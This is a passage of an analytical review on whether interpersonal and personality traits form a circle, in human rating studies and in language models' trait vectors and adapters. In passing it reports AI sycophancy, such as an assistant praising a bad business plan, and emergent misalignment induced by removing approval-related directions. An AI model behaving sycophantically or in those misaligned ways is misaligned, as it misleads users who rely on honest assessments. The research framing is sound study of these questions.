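The same kind of model fit adolescents less well. In *Psychometric properties of the Inventory of Interpersonal Problems (IIP-C)*, Israel and Langeveld (2021) gave the inventory to 62 Norwegian psychiatric outpatients aged 14 to 18. The CFI was .918, but the RMSEA was .131, and its 90% interval was wide (.079 to .182) because the sample was so small. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), which is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the predicted one, was .281. Israel and Langeveld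 call this acceptable because it is below .80, but that appears to be a mistake for the customary limit of .08, which the SRMR exceeds by more than a factor of three.

They had fixed every loading in advance, including those on the distress factor, so some of the misfit may come from distress and not from the circle. Their published correlations make it possible to look at the circle directly. The table averages them by the distance between scales, next to the same averages for two questionnaires without a large general factor:

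| Distance | Adjectives (Gaines and colleagues, 401 students) | Workplace norms (Locke, development data) | Problems (Israel and Langeveld, raw scores) | Problems, after subtracting each patient's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | .47 | .58 | .63 | .33 |
| 90° | .06 | .06 | .42 | −.06 |
| 135° | −.33 | −.43 | .23 | −.44 |
| 180° | −.67 | −.65 | .16 | −.64 |

In the adolescents' raw scores, even opposite problems correlate positively on average, but the correlations still fall steadily with distance around the circle. Subtracting each person's average from their eight scale scores makes the correlations look much like those of the other two questionnaires. Part of that change is automatic, because the subtraction forces the mean correlation among the scales down to about −.14. But it does not force the correlations into the order a circle predicts, so there is a recognisable circle even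 in this sample, which has the worst fit statistics.

Weide and colleagues found that distress correlated at .57 with neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. This suggests that distress is more than a habit of complaining, though some researchers have treated it as one and discarded it. Distress is also related to one of the axes, since people with more submissive problems reported more distress in all four of Wendt and colleagues' samples, with correlations of about .3.

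Subtracting the average works here because all eight scales describe something undesirable, so distress raises all of them. This reasoning would not apply to a language model's traits if they ranged from kind to cruel, because not all of them would be undesirable.

### Uneven spacing

When Weide and colleagues let the spacing vary, the gaps between neighbouring scales ranged from 25 to 74 degrees. With the overly nurturant scale at 0 degrees, the domineering scale lay at 137 degrees instead of the expected 90. They suspect that the wording of the items is responsible. One item on the domineering scale, "I am too aggressive toward others", describes behaviour that is cold as well as dominant.

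The typical error was 29 degrees, but about half of it comes from using the nurturant scale as the starting point, since rotating the whole circle to its best position reduces the error to about 14 degrees.

Other researchers have found less cause for concern. According to Acton and Revelle, Gurtman and Pincus confirmed in a 2000 reanalysis that Wiggins's scales were unevenly spaced but judged the differences too small to matter for assessing people. Wendt and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of equal spacing and equal communalities and found no consistent improvement.

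Uneven spacing could matter more to the developer who wants warmth without sycophancy. In Weide and colleagues' data, the exploitable scale was 25 degrees from the nurturant scale, compared with 45 degrees in an evenly spaced circle. If sycophancy were also 25 degrees from warmth, removing it from the warmth vector would leave about 18% of the warmth instead of half.

Weide and colleagues also tested how far the loadings depart from a perfect circle once the model includes distress. In their conventional maximum-likelihood model, they fixed the loadings on warmth and dominance at the values for a perfect circle, which gave a CFI of .94 and an RMSEA of .11. In their Bayesian model, the loadings started from the same values but could shift to fit the data, and the fit improved to a CFI of .98 and an RMSEA of .09. The resulting loadings matched a perfect circle almost exactly, with a congruence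 of .98, where 1 means identical proportions.

The congruence of .98 overstates how closely the loadings fit a circle, because the Bayesian model assumes that they lie near their ideal positions. When the researchers instead estimated the loadings freely and rotated them to match the circle as closely as possible, the congruence was only .80 for dominance and .74 for warmth. However, making the Bayesian model's starting assumption ten times looser barely lowered its congruence, so the loadings are probably still close to a circle.

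### Words and behaviour

All the evidence so far consists of ratings made with trait words. "Warm" and "cold" are opposites in meaning, so respondents who knew which words go together, but nothing about the person they were rating, could still produce ratings that form a rough circle. A language model might also learn these relations between words from text without behaving in line with them.

Locke's respondents described their colleagues and not themselves, so his data can partly show whether ratings reflect only the meanings of words. In a field study of 38 teams, team membership accounted for 41% of the variance in ratings on the cold scale and 17% on the dominant scale. If the ratings reflected only word meanings, teammates would agree no more than people on different teams. The ratings evidently reflect something about how the teams behave, although respondents may still have filled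 in the details from their knowledge of words.

Other researchers have observers rate behaviour as it happens instead of using adjectives. *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* (Ramer, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. An observer watches a video of a conversation and tracks one person's behaviour from moment to moment by moving a joystick left and right for warmth and up and down for dominance.

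*A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses* reports that observers of psychotherapy sessions agreed more about dominance (.82 to .84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about warmth (.49 to .54). The two axes also seem to depend on different things. In an earlier study of married couples, summarised by Ramer and colleagues, a person's average warmth depended most on which couple they belonged to, while their average dominance depended most on the person. Ramer and colleagues largely replicated these results with 61 pairs of parents and adolescents.

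This is good evidence that warmth and dominance are visible in behaviour and can vary separately. It can't show that behaviour forms a circle, because the joystick has only two axes and everything it records lies in their plane. A proper test would have observers score all eight octants separately and then check the 28 correlations between them. Without such a test, the case for a circle depends on questionnaires.

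### Does warmth invite warmth?

Interpersonal theory also predicts how people respond to each other. According to the principle of complementarity, as stated in *A real-time assessment of interpersonal complementarity*, people encourage their partners to be similar to them in warmth and opposite in dominance. On the circle, behaviour at angle a invites a reply at angle −a. A friendly, assertive remark at 45 degrees invites a friendly, deferential reply at 315 degrees, and cold dominance at 135 degrees invites cold submission at 225 degrees.

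Correlations between evenly spaced traits look the same however one rotates the axes, so the circle does not imply complementarity. The complementarity rule for replies holds only if the axes are warmth and dominance. If complementarity is real, it gives a reason to prefer those axes over extraversion and agreeableness.

Several studies of live conversation support it. In Sadler, Ethier and colleagues' *Are We on the Same Wavelength?* (2009), observers used the joystick to track the behaviour of 50 mixed-sex pairs, and in most pairs the partners' behaviour rose and fell in shared cycles. In a study described in PsyPost's *Greater interpersonal complementarity during romantic conflict predicts enhanced relationship quality* (2023), couples discussed a conflict for eight minutes, and partners tended to match each other in warmth and differ in dominance.

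The strength of the effect depends on the situation and can also depend on who the partners are. Ramer and colleagues cite work by Hopwood and colleagues, who found that strangers matched each other's warmth more closely than people who knew each other did, but their pairing of dominance with submission was weaker. During conflict, partners matched warmth least and complemented each other's dominance most. In a study of 60 pairs of roommates who rated each other, *Gender differences in interpersonal complementarity within roommate dyads*, women showed more complementarity than men.

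Some apparent complementarity may arise simply because people are often friendly. If two people are each warm in 80% of their turns and pay no attention to each other, a warm remark will still get a warm reply 80% of the time. To show that warmth invites warmth, researchers have to show that warm replies are more common after warm remarks than after cold ones. Tracey took these base rates into account in *An Examination of the Complementarity of Interpersonal Behavior*, which analyzed 80 pairs of women. In *Levels of interpersonal complementarity*, Tracey measured complementarity in four ways, from whole personalities down to single exchanges with the base rates removed. The four measures formed a graded series, so a result about personalities may be weak evidence of what happens from one remark to the next.

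The results also depend on who does the rating. Harrison (2001) found that when participants rated both themselves and their partners, friendly people showed complementarity in warmth but hostile people did not. When Harrison compared the partners' self-ratings, the results were inconsistent. Someone who likes their partner may rate both of them as warm, which would make them appear to match even if they differ in warmth.

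The more disputed half of the principle is that dominance invites submission. In *Test of personality and complementarity in dyadic interactions using sequential analyses*, Larizza-Savas set out to examine claims that it does not, and that some people are dominant and others submissive whoever they are with. In the joystick studies, partners adjusted to each other within a single conversation, which counts against the strongest version of this view.

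Complementarity seems to be a real tendency, but it varies too much to use as a rule. If a language model learned it from human conversation, a friendly and assertive user would move the model towards 315 degrees, where sycophancy may lie, even if no one had steered the model's warmth.

The circle is a useful approximation of how interpersonal traits are arranged in people. It usually puts the traits in the right order, so it gives a reasonable first guess about which ones will rise and fall together. The 45-degree spacing between neighboring traits is much less reliable.

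## Evidence from human ratings of personality as a whole

The interpersonal circle leaves out many of the traits a developer wants in an assistant, such as diligence or curiosity, because they have little to do with how the assistant treats people. Psychologists usually describe personality as a whole with the Big Five: extraversion (talkative, assertive), agreeableness (kind, sympathetic), conscientiousness (organised, precise), emotional stability (not moody or anxious) and openness (creative, imaginative). Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism, and openness is also called intellect.

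Researchers found these factors by asking people to rate themselves or others on hundreds of adjectives and then looking for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) points out that the usual method forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated. The five factors are therefore independent partly because of the method.

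### How the interpersonal plane fits in

Extraversion and agreeableness lie in roughly the same plane as dominance and warmth. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* (2013) divides extraversion into assertiveness and enthusiasm, and agreeableness into compassion and politeness. In three samples of 469, 294 and 409 people, these four narrower traits matched octants of the interpersonal circle. Measures of affiliation fell between enthusiasm and compassion, as the researchers had predicted.

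If the four traits occupy neighbouring octants, from assertiveness at 90 degrees down to politeness at 315, extraversion as a whole falls at 67.5 degrees and agreeableness at 337.5. This rotation of 22.5 degrees is the same as in PsychAdapter and about half of what Markey and Markey measured. It probably depends on the questionnaire, since more items about assertiveness will move extraversion closer to dominance. A developer can therefore rely on the plane more than on any fixed conversion between the two pairs of axes.

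### Ten circles instead of one

Hofstee and colleagues treated each of the ten pairs of Big Five factors as a circle. Their abridged Big Five circumplex places each adjective in the plane of the two factors on which it loads most strongly and ignores the other three. An adjective is pure if it lies within 15 degrees of an axis, so its largest loading is at least 3.73 times its second largest. Otherwise it is a blend. "Dominant", for example, blends high extraversion with low agreeableness.

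They applied this scheme to 540 adjectives, using 320 students' ratings of themselves and 316 ratings of someone the student knew well and liked. Of the 456 adjectives that loaded at least .20 on some factor, only 67 were pure, or about 15%. The figure would be 100% with perfect simple structure and about 2.5% if the adjectives pointed in random directions in five dimensions. So traits gather near the axes to some extent, although the researchers had rotated the axes to bring this out, and most traits are still blends. Only 17 adjectives loaded at least .20 on three factors, so few traits need more than two.

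Some factors also have more pure words than others. The high end of conscientiousness has 11, including "organised" and "neat", while the high end of emotional stability has only "unenvious". Emotional stability mostly modifies other traits, as in "patient", which also involves agreeableness.

According to Hofstee and colleagues, Gerard Saucier found in 1992 that the plane of agreeableness and emotional stability was the most circular of all, meaning the least like simple structure. In their own data, however, traits were spread more evenly around the interpersonal plane. Both findings can be true, because a plane can have many traits between its axes even if most of them lie along one diagonal. In the plane of agreeableness and emotional stability, about four in five of the blends that Hofstee and colleagues list combine two favourable ends or two unfavourable ones. For example, 24 adjectives,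 such as "tolerant", combine high agreeableness with emotional stability, but only seven, such as "sentimental", combine high agreeableness with instability. In the interpersonal plane, just over half of the blends match in this way.

Some traits that look interpersonal also lie partly outside the interpersonal plane. "Self-confident" and "self-assured" are among Wiggins's revised adjectives, but they load almost as strongly on emotional stability as on the interpersonal factor (.42 against .53, and .45 against .48). If only those two factors are considered, both adjectives point about 40 degrees out of the plane. A dominance vector extracted from a language model using prompts about confidence could tilt the same way, and steering with it might make the model calmer as well as more dominant.

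About 40% of negated adjectives did not fall directly opposite their root. For example, "aggressive" indicates only extraversion, but "unaggressive" combines introversion with agreeableness. This is another reason to extract the vectors for both ends of a trait separately.

Hofstee and colleagues also examined Holland's six types of vocational interest, whose correlations come fairly close to a circle. They placed Holland's adjectives for each type among the Big Five. The Social type was purely agreeable and the Enterprising type purely extraverted, while the Investigative and Artistic types mainly involved intellect and opposite ends of conscientiousness. The descriptions therefore involve at least four dimensions, even though the types' scores nearly fit in two.

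### A circle for all of personality

Some psychologists propose a single circle that covers all five factors. Strus, Łakuta and Cieciuch (2021), in *Anankastia or Psychoticism?*, use the circumplex of personality metatraits, a model that two of them helped to develop. A metatrait is a broad trait that combines several of the Big Five:

| Angle | Metatrait | Combination of the Big Five |
|---|---|---|
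| 0° | plasticity | extraversion + openness + emotional stability |
| 45° | integration | all five |
| 90° | stability | agreeableness + conscientiousness + emotional stability |
| 135° | self-restraint | agreeableness + conscientiousness − extraversion − openness |

The other four metatraits are the opposites of these. Integration runs from well-adjusted to maladjusted, so the general evaluative factor becomes one diameter of the circle. A developer using this model could therefore have both a circle and a good-to-bad dimension.

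Strus and colleagues gave a questionnaire with nine items for each metatrait to 242 and then 355 adults, mostly in central Poland. A strict circular model had an RMSEA of .089 in one sample and .097 in the other. Both values exceed the usual limit but are within the lenient limit of .13 that the researchers adopted. They are also better than most values for interpersonal questionnaires.

However, the same circle would appear even if the Big Five were completely independent. Suppose that each metatrait scale is an equal mixture of the factors in the table. Stability mixes three factors and integration mixes five, including the same three, so the two correlate at 3/√(3 × 5), or .77. Working out every pair in this way gives:

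| Distance on the circle | Correlations with five independent factors |
|---|---|
| 45° | .58 or .77 |
| 90° | −.33, 0 or .33 |
| 135° | −.77 or −.58 |
| 180° | −1 |

All 288 predictions of the order test hold, and two components explain more than 98% of the variance. The circle comes from how the scales mix the factors, so its good fit is weak evidence that personality has only two main dimensions.

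A better test is whether the Big Five correlate as the metatraits require. Extraversion and openness, for example, should rise together because both belong to plasticity. Replication Index reports that they correlated at only .13 and .18 in two online samples, no higher than many other pairs. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, which make up stability, correlated at .23 to .28 in one questionnaire but only .13 to .20 in the other. If these correlations are typical, the metatraits are useful summaries, but a developer could not predict a model's openness from its extraversion.

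### How many dimensions?

The number of dimensions depends partly on the language and the choice of words. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in English and 12 other languages and found that the Big Five appeared more clearly in some than in others. The HEXACO model adds honesty-humility as a sixth factor. Saucier and colleagues favour three factors for their reliability, since studies in nine languages all found versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

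Peabody and Goldberg regard the selection of traits as by far the most important influence on any such structure. The number of factors also affects how circular the planes look. Saucier and colleagues cite Italian research in which planes from a three-factor solution were much more evenly filled than planes from a five-factor one. A study of trait vectors could likewise reach different conclusions about circles depending on how many components the researcher kept.

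### The good-to-bad dimension

Before rotation, the largest dimension in these ratings is close to general approval of the person being rated. In American and German data, Saucier and colleagues found that adjectives' loadings on this dimension correlated at .93 to .97 with how desirable people considered the adjectives. This could mean that some people have better personalities overall, or that some raters are more generous.

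A post on Replication Index attributes the general factor to generous rating. It cites a 2006 study by Colin DeYoung, which compared ratings from different people and found no general factor shared between them. The post comes from a party to this dispute, who helped develop a model with an explicit factor for rating bias, but it also gives figures that we can check. In one questionnaire, each of the five scales loaded about .4 on the bias factor, with neuroticism reversed. Bias alone would then produce correlations of about .15 between the scales, and the observed average was .17.

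Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, tried to remove the bias by rewording questionnaire items. For example, "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which sounds less like a virtue. They found little support for a general factor in the reworded questionnaire, unlike in standard ones. This is good evidence that approval accounts for the factor, but the rewording may also have changed what the items measure, since someone who is *only* pleased by systematic order seems more rigid than someone who likes order.

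Comparing people's self-ratings with ratings by acquaintances gives a more mixed result. Using sets of six adjectives, Saucier and colleagues found that the average correlation between the two was .44 for sets that captured the good-to-bad dimension, .52 for the Big Five and .56 for sets balanced to be neutral. People agree least about how good somebody is, as we would expect if bias plays a part, but the correlation is still well above zero. Some of this agreement may come from descriptive content in the adjectives, since the good-to-bad dimension often overlaps with agreeableness. Saucier and colleagues also warn that removing desirability from ratings removes real information about people.

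A language model's trait vectors don't come from self-ratings, so this kind of bias can't affect them directly, but the model learned from text in which people praise and criticise others, and may have picked up the same tendency to group good traits together. *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation* describes a design that could help test this. Its 619 participants rated adjectives in balanced sets of four, such as "unambitious", "easy-going", "driven" and "workaholic". A researcher could extract a vector for each word and check whether "workaholic" is closer to "driven", which has similar content, or to "unambitious", which is also a criticism.

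When Saucier and colleagues removed evaluation from the ratings, the remaining traits formed a different circle. One axis ran from assertive to unassertive and was nearly the same as dominance. The other ran from "loose" (affectionate, playful, disorganised) to "tight" (thorough, stern, cold). Neither of the scales at its two ends correlated with any interpersonal octant at more than .35 in absolute value. Warmth is a favourable trait, so removing evaluation meant combining it with less favourable ones, such as being disorganised.

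With raw scores, the RMSEA for a strict circle was .076 in the sample used to choose the adjectives and .102 in a new sample of 187 students, compared with .117 for Wiggins's adjectives in the new sample. The neutral circle therefore fits slightly better than the interpersonal one, although it too relies on selected words. Subtracting a good-to-bad direction from a model's trait vectors before looking for the interpersonal circle would probably preserve the dominance axis but could remove part of the warmth axis.

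### Warmth with dominance and warmth with competence

Social psychologists often use another pair of dimensions, warmth and competence. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found that people's impressions of others varied along two dimensions, one social and one intellectual, each running from good to bad. Susan Fiske and colleagues argued in 2007 that warmth and competence are the main dimensions on which people judge individuals and groups.

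The adjectives that Hofstee and colleagues studied suggest that competence is different from dominance, though the two are easy to confuse because both planes contain warmth. "Dominant" blends extraversion with disagreeableness, whereas "efficient" is purely conscientious and "intelligent" blends intellect with emotional stability. Competence is also plainly favourable, while dominance includes being bossy.

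An assistant could be competent but submissive, recognizing that a business plan is bad but praising it anyway. Finding warmth and competence at right angles in a language model would therefore not show the angle between warmth and dominance. A test of the interpersonal circle also needs the positions of blends such as arrogant and unassuming, which would still be unknown. Likewise, finding the interpersonal circle would not show where competence belongs.

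The two kinds of study may measure different things. Research on warmth and competence usually measures how people judge others. A language model could describe nurses as warm and surgeons as competent without its own behaviour being organised along those dimensions.

Whether human traits form a circle or lie along axes therefore depends on which traits a researcher includes. Interpersonal traits come fairly close to a circle, while words for being organised tend to gather near an axis. If a study includes hundreds of traits from across personality, we should expect several dimensions, the largest of which probably runs from good to bad. A search for one circle among all of a language model's traits could therefore fail even if its interpersonal traits formed a circle.

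## Evidence from the geometry of trait vectors inside models

Several research groups have extracted vectors for many traits from the same language model and compared their directions. None used a separate vector for each of the eight octants of the interpersonal circle, so their results can't confirm or rule out that structure. The results do show roughly how many dimensions are needed to describe a model's traits and which dimensions are largest, which helps in judging the rival structures.

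### A match with human impressions

Geng and colleagues compared a model's traits with the traits people see in fictional characters. Their human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77 million ratings of 2,125 characters on scales with two poles, such as cowardly–brave. Two scales correlate if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. The researchers tabulated these correlations for 385 scales and made a second table of the similarities between the corresponding vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model with public weights.

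The two tables correlate at .765. When the researchers shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, the correlation stayed close to zero, with a standard deviation of .004. Removing pairs of near-synonyms, which any model of language would place together, only lowers the correlation to .708. The match is closest for scales such as empath–psychopath and almost disappears for scales such as Coke–Pepsi, on which most characters have no clear position.

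The choice of characters is a less obvious source of agreement between the human ratings and the model's vectors. To bring out a trait, Geng and colleagues had the model play the five characters with the highest human ratings on it and the five with the lowest. The 385 scales had 3,850 slots in total, but only 877 different characters filled them, so each character was used for more than four scales on average. If people rate the same villain as both the cruellest and the most vengeful, that villain shapes the vectors for both traits, and the human correlation carries over into the model's vectors. Prompts that name only the trait avoid this problem. On the 220 scales where both kinds of prompt worked, trait-only prompts gave a correlation of .635, compared with .775 for prompts that also named a character, so most of the match does not depend on the characters.

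The vectors also pick up traits in text the model did not write. Geng and colleagues gave the model lines spoken by 256 other characters and measured how similar its activations were to each vector. For the median character, these scores correlated at .33 with the human ratings. One mismatch was Robin Hood's companion Little John, who speaks bluntly and scores as cold on the vectors, although people rate him as warm. A warmth vector may therefore capture a warm manner of speaking more than kindness. A developer who wants an assistant to be kind while delivering bad news needs to know which of the two a vector controls.

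The 385 vectors vary mainly along two components. The first, which Geng and colleagues call competence, explains 37% of the variance and runs from ignorant, vague and lazy to knowledgeable, precise and diligent. The second explains 22% and runs from cold and cruel to warm and kind. The third explains less than 10%. The first two closely match the intellectual and social dimensions that Rosenberg and colleagues found in people's impressions of others in 1968.

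Principal components are always at right angles, so this analysis could not have found warmth and competence at any other angle. But if warm traits and competent traits had been strongly correlated, the first component would have blended them into a single good-to-bad dimension. Instead, each component has its own set of traits, which counts against a single general evaluative factor and favours two roughly independent axes, each running from bad to good. These two axes explain 59% of the variance, and explaining 90% takes 21 components.

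### Why two-pole scales are a weak test of a circle

The plane that Geng and colleagues found contains warmth, but none of the traits they list as typical of either component is a plain measure of dominance, so the plane is not the interpersonal one.

The two-pole scales are another obstacle because the order of the poles is arbitrary. A vector from cold to warm would lie at 0 degrees on the interpersonal circle, but at 180 if the poles were swapped. The eight octants therefore reduce to four scales: cold–warm, aloof–gregarious, submissive–dominant and unassuming–arrogant.

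Four scales give only six similarities to check, instead of the 28 that eight scales would give. In a perfect circle, four of the six would be .71 and the other two would be 0, ignoring signs. Correlated axes could match that pattern by chance fairly easily. Researchers also can't check whether similarity rises again beyond the opposite trait.

A fairer test could compare the average activations for each pole with a neutral baseline instead of with the opposite pole. It could reuse much of this material, because Geng and colleagues average the activations for each pole separately.

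### The largest dimension

*The Assistant Axis* maps 240 traits in three larger models. Each vector points towards a named trait, so its sign has a meaning. Opposites are still partly built in, because the prompts for the contrasting responses asked for the opposing behaviour and not just for the absence of the trait. The table shows three of the five most extreme traits at each end of the first three components, along with the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance:

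| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | methodical, calm, conscientious ↔ edgy, whimsical, mercurial | calm, methodical, conscientious ↔ mercurial, irreverent, manic | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious ↔ flippant, petty, bitter |
| Second | literal, efficient, understated ↔ charismatic, curious, generous | literal, avoidant, grounded ↔ rhetorical, eloquent, artistic | reserved, detached, grounded ↔ rhetorical, dramatic, artistic |
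| Third | accommodating, empathetic, gregarious ↔ dominant, arrogant, bombastic | benevolent, forgiving, empathetic ↔ cynical, callous, erudite | casual, accessible, empathetic ↔ technical, bombastic, erudite |
| Needed for 70% | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The first component is much the same in all three models, and the traits' positions on it correlate above .81 between models. The researchers interpret it as running from traits we expect of an assistant to traits its developers would discourage. In Llama it is close to a good-to-bad dimension. In Gemma and Qwen, the discouraged end includes "whimsical" or "irreverent", which are not really bad traits, and Qwen's other end includes "solemn". In these two models, the component looks more like the axis from "tight" to "loose" that Saucier and colleagues found in human ratings after removing evaluation.

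A dimension like this could come from training the model to be an assistant. The researchers checked a related case in Gemma, using roles such as analyst and bard instead of traits. They compared the trained model with the version from before assistant training, and the first components had a cosine similarity of .93. This suggests that the dimension comes mostly from ordinary text. However, both versions processed the same responses, all generated by the trained one, which may account for some of the similarity.

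Interpersonal traits only become prominent on the third component. In Gemma, this component runs from "accommodating" and "empathetic" to "dominant" and "arrogant", which is roughly the diagonal of the interpersonal circle from 315 to 135 degrees. Gemma's second component, from "understated" to "charismatic" and "generous", is a little like the other diagonal. Of these maps, Gemma's comes closest to the interpersonal plane, but "gregarious" is out of place at the accommodating end. The pattern does not appear in Qwen or Llama, whose third components run from warmth to specialised knowledge. Several correlated axes describe the 240-trait map best, and the largest of them in Llama resembles an evaluative factor.

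*Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, also reports a good-to-bad direction that affects behaviour. They mapped the Big Five, the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and traits such as evil and sycophancy while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow and apparently harmless data makes it behave harmfully in general. Removing directions related to social approval raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above 40%, and amplifying them lowered it to below 3%. The arrangement of the traits hardly changed when harmful training made the model misaligned. A good-to-bad direction can therefore matter a great deal to safety without being the only direction, and it can coexist with a circular arrangement of traits.

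### When right angles mean little

Claims that traits are independent usually rest on cosine similarities near zero, but random directions in a space with many dimensions also have cosine similarities near zero. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Qwen 2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions at each layer, so the standard deviation is .017 and almost all pairs of random directions are between 87 and 93 degrees apart. We would therefore expect a near-right angle between warmth and dominance even if both vectors were noise. Evidence for a circle has to come from traits that blend the two, such as gregariousness.

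The average similarity can mislead as well. Across all the pairs in Geng and colleagues' map it is only .003, but the arbitrary signs make positive and negative values cancel. Effective rank avoids this problem. It expresses how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, and a common version, the participation ratio, is

effective rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances of the components. Vectors at right angles to one another have an effective rank equal to their number. Vectors spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, however many there are. A second version, which uses the entropy of the components' shares, gives equal or higher values.

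For n vectors of equal length, the participation ratio can also be written as

effective rank = n / (1 + (n − 1)c²)

where c² is the average squared cosine similarity between them. Geng and colleagues report a value of 5.16 for their 385 vectors, which is about what we would get by spreading them evenly over five dimensions. If the vectors are of similar length, a typical pair has a similarity of about .44 in one direction or the other, some 26 times the figure for random directions. Independent axes for each trait are therefore out of the question in this model.

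*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reached a different result with shorter lists of traits. The study compared three lists in three families of models. Vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into types, had effective ranks of 97% to 99%, compared with 85% for an ad hoc list. The researchers concluded that independence depends mainly on the design of the list and much less on the model.

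The difference between these percentages is smaller than it seems. With five traits, the second formula gives a typical similarity of .09 at 97% and .21 at 85%, and the entropy version would give about .13 and .3. The effective rank can also be high even when two traits are close together. If two of five traits are 45 degrees apart and all the other pairs are at right angles, the effective rank is still 83%.

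The high values for the Big Five also don't favour independent axes over a circle, because psychologists developed the five factors to be nearly independent. If traits lay on a perfect circle, a list of only warmth and dominance would have an effective rank of 100%, and adding the other six octants would reduce it to 25% without any change in the model.

The trait list is probably not the only influence, because other researchers found strongly related vectors for the same Big Five. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) extracted one vector per factor from texts labelled as high or low on it. In four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, three components explained 93% to 96% of the variance among the five vectors. For comparison, three components would explain 60% for five vectors at right angles, or 75% if the analysis first subtracted their mean.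 The first component alone explained at least half, and the reported shares imply an effective rank of only about 2.5 to 2.8. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim) also found that Big Five vectors depended on one another in two model families.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues describe their result as a shared low-rank subspace. This counts against independent axes, but correlated axes, a general evaluative factor or a plane of blends could all produce it, and five vectors are too few to distinguish between them. The contrast with the 97% to 99% result suggests that the geometry depends on how researchers extract the vectors as well as which traits they choose. A developer therefore can't assume that two traits are independent in one model because another study found them independent.

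### Traits trained into the weights

Another way to map traits is to train each one into a model and compare the resulting weight changes. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) does this for 134 adjectives in Qwen3.5-4B. It is a working draft, dated 8 September 2026, of a post for the forum LessWrong. Some experiments were still running, so its figures may change.

For each of 134 adjectives, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of changes that can be added to the model's weights. One hundred of the adjectives are standard markers of the Big Five, 20 for each factor, and the other 34 come from a broader list. A second model described each trait and then wrote pairs of replies, one from a character with the trait and one from a character with the opposite trait. The researchers trained each adapter to make the original model prefer the reply that shows the trait.

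Adapters for the same pole of a factor had an average cosine similarity of +.24, compared with −.08 for opposite poles. All 134 adapters share a common direction, which accounts for about 8% of their squared size. If the reported similarities include this direction, it raises both averages, and removing it would change them to about +.17 and −.17, the symmetry expected of axes with two poles.

The training method helps create this opposition. In a second stage, the researchers trained adapters to imitate transcripts of the model in character, with no opposite character to reject. Opposite poles then had a similarity of +.12, partly because all these adapters had learned the same habit of talking about themselves.

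Factor analysis of the first-stage adapters gave five factors. The draft compares them with the Big Five using congruence, for which .85 is the usual minimum for a fair match:

| Factor | Closest of the Big Five | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | agreeableness | .66 |
| Competence | conscientiousness | .57 |
| Fearful withdrawal | emotional stability | .41 |
| Arousal | extraversion | .54 |
| Imagination | intellect | .68 |

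None of the factors reaches .85. Fearful withdrawal and arousal each mix extraversion with emotional stability, so they seem to span roughly the same plane as those two factors, with the axes rotated. No factor corresponds to dominance.

Two control experiments suggest that the factors reflect the traits. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each adjective's pairs, no factors appeared. When they gave each adjective another adjective's training data, the factors followed the data rather than the names. The same five factors also appeared in the activations of the unmodified model when the researchers prompted it with the trait descriptions. A trait's position in one map explained 74% of the variance in its position in the other, although both maps used the same descriptions.

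Unlike a principal component analysis, this analysis allowed the factors to correlate. According to *Geometry*, a page on the project's website, the largest correlation between any two factors was .28, which favours axes that are independent or weakly correlated. But the choice of adjectives also favours this result, because each of the standard Big Five markers belongs to a single factor, so few fall between factors. Wiggins's items have the opposite bias, because he selected them to form a circle.

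The draft gives little support to a general evaluative factor. *Weight-space geometry*, part of the project's wiki, describes the opposition between poles as specific to each factor, not the result of one overall direction from good to bad. *Factors and axes*, on the same wiki, reports that the largest principal component has a cosine similarity of +.82 with agreeableness and −.70 with conscientiousness. This component runs from emotional outpouring to orderly composure, so agreeableness and conscientiousness lie at opposite ends even though both are desirable.

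The component is 35 degrees from agreeableness and 46 degrees from the reverse of conscientiousness, so agreeableness and the reverse of conscientiousness are at most 81 degrees apart. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are therefore at least 99 degrees apart, whereas in human ratings they tend to correlate positively. If behaviour follows this geometry, a developer who makes this model more agreeable will also make it slightly less careful. That would be consistent with the finding that models trained for warmth give more wrong answers, even if warmth and sycophancy were unconnected.

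The researchers on this project had earlier reported that trait words cover the two leading dimensions more evenly than chance, by 2.3 standard deviations, which would have fitted a circle better. They withdrew the claim after switching from principal components to factors, because the coverage was then no more even than chance. The two dimensions were not warmth and dominance in either version, so even the original claim would not have shown an interpersonal circle. Two dimensions also capture much less of the variance here than in Geng and colleagues' map, since it takes 20 components to capture half of the variance among the adapters. Some of the difference probably comes from details of each adapter's training data that have little to do with its trait.

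Two adapters can be nearly at right angles even when they were trained on the same trait. The researchers retrained 40 of the traits from a different random starting point, and the two adapters for the same trait had an average cosine similarity of just .018. The similarity was this low because an adapter can only change the weights within a small, randomly chosen subspace, and two such subspaces barely overlap. Each new adapter was still closer to its own original than to any of the other 133, and the similarities between traits were almost identical in the two runs, with a correlation of .997. Researchers can therefore compare the layout of traits across training runs, but not the raw angle between a vector from one run and a vector from another.

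### From angles to behaviour

These maps are useful to a developer only if traits that are close together in the geometry also change together in behaviour. The weight-space draft tested this by steering the model in 72 directions spread evenly over three leading components and having another language model score the results. The angle between two directions correlated at .65 with the difference between their scores, so the geometry predicts behaviour moderately well.

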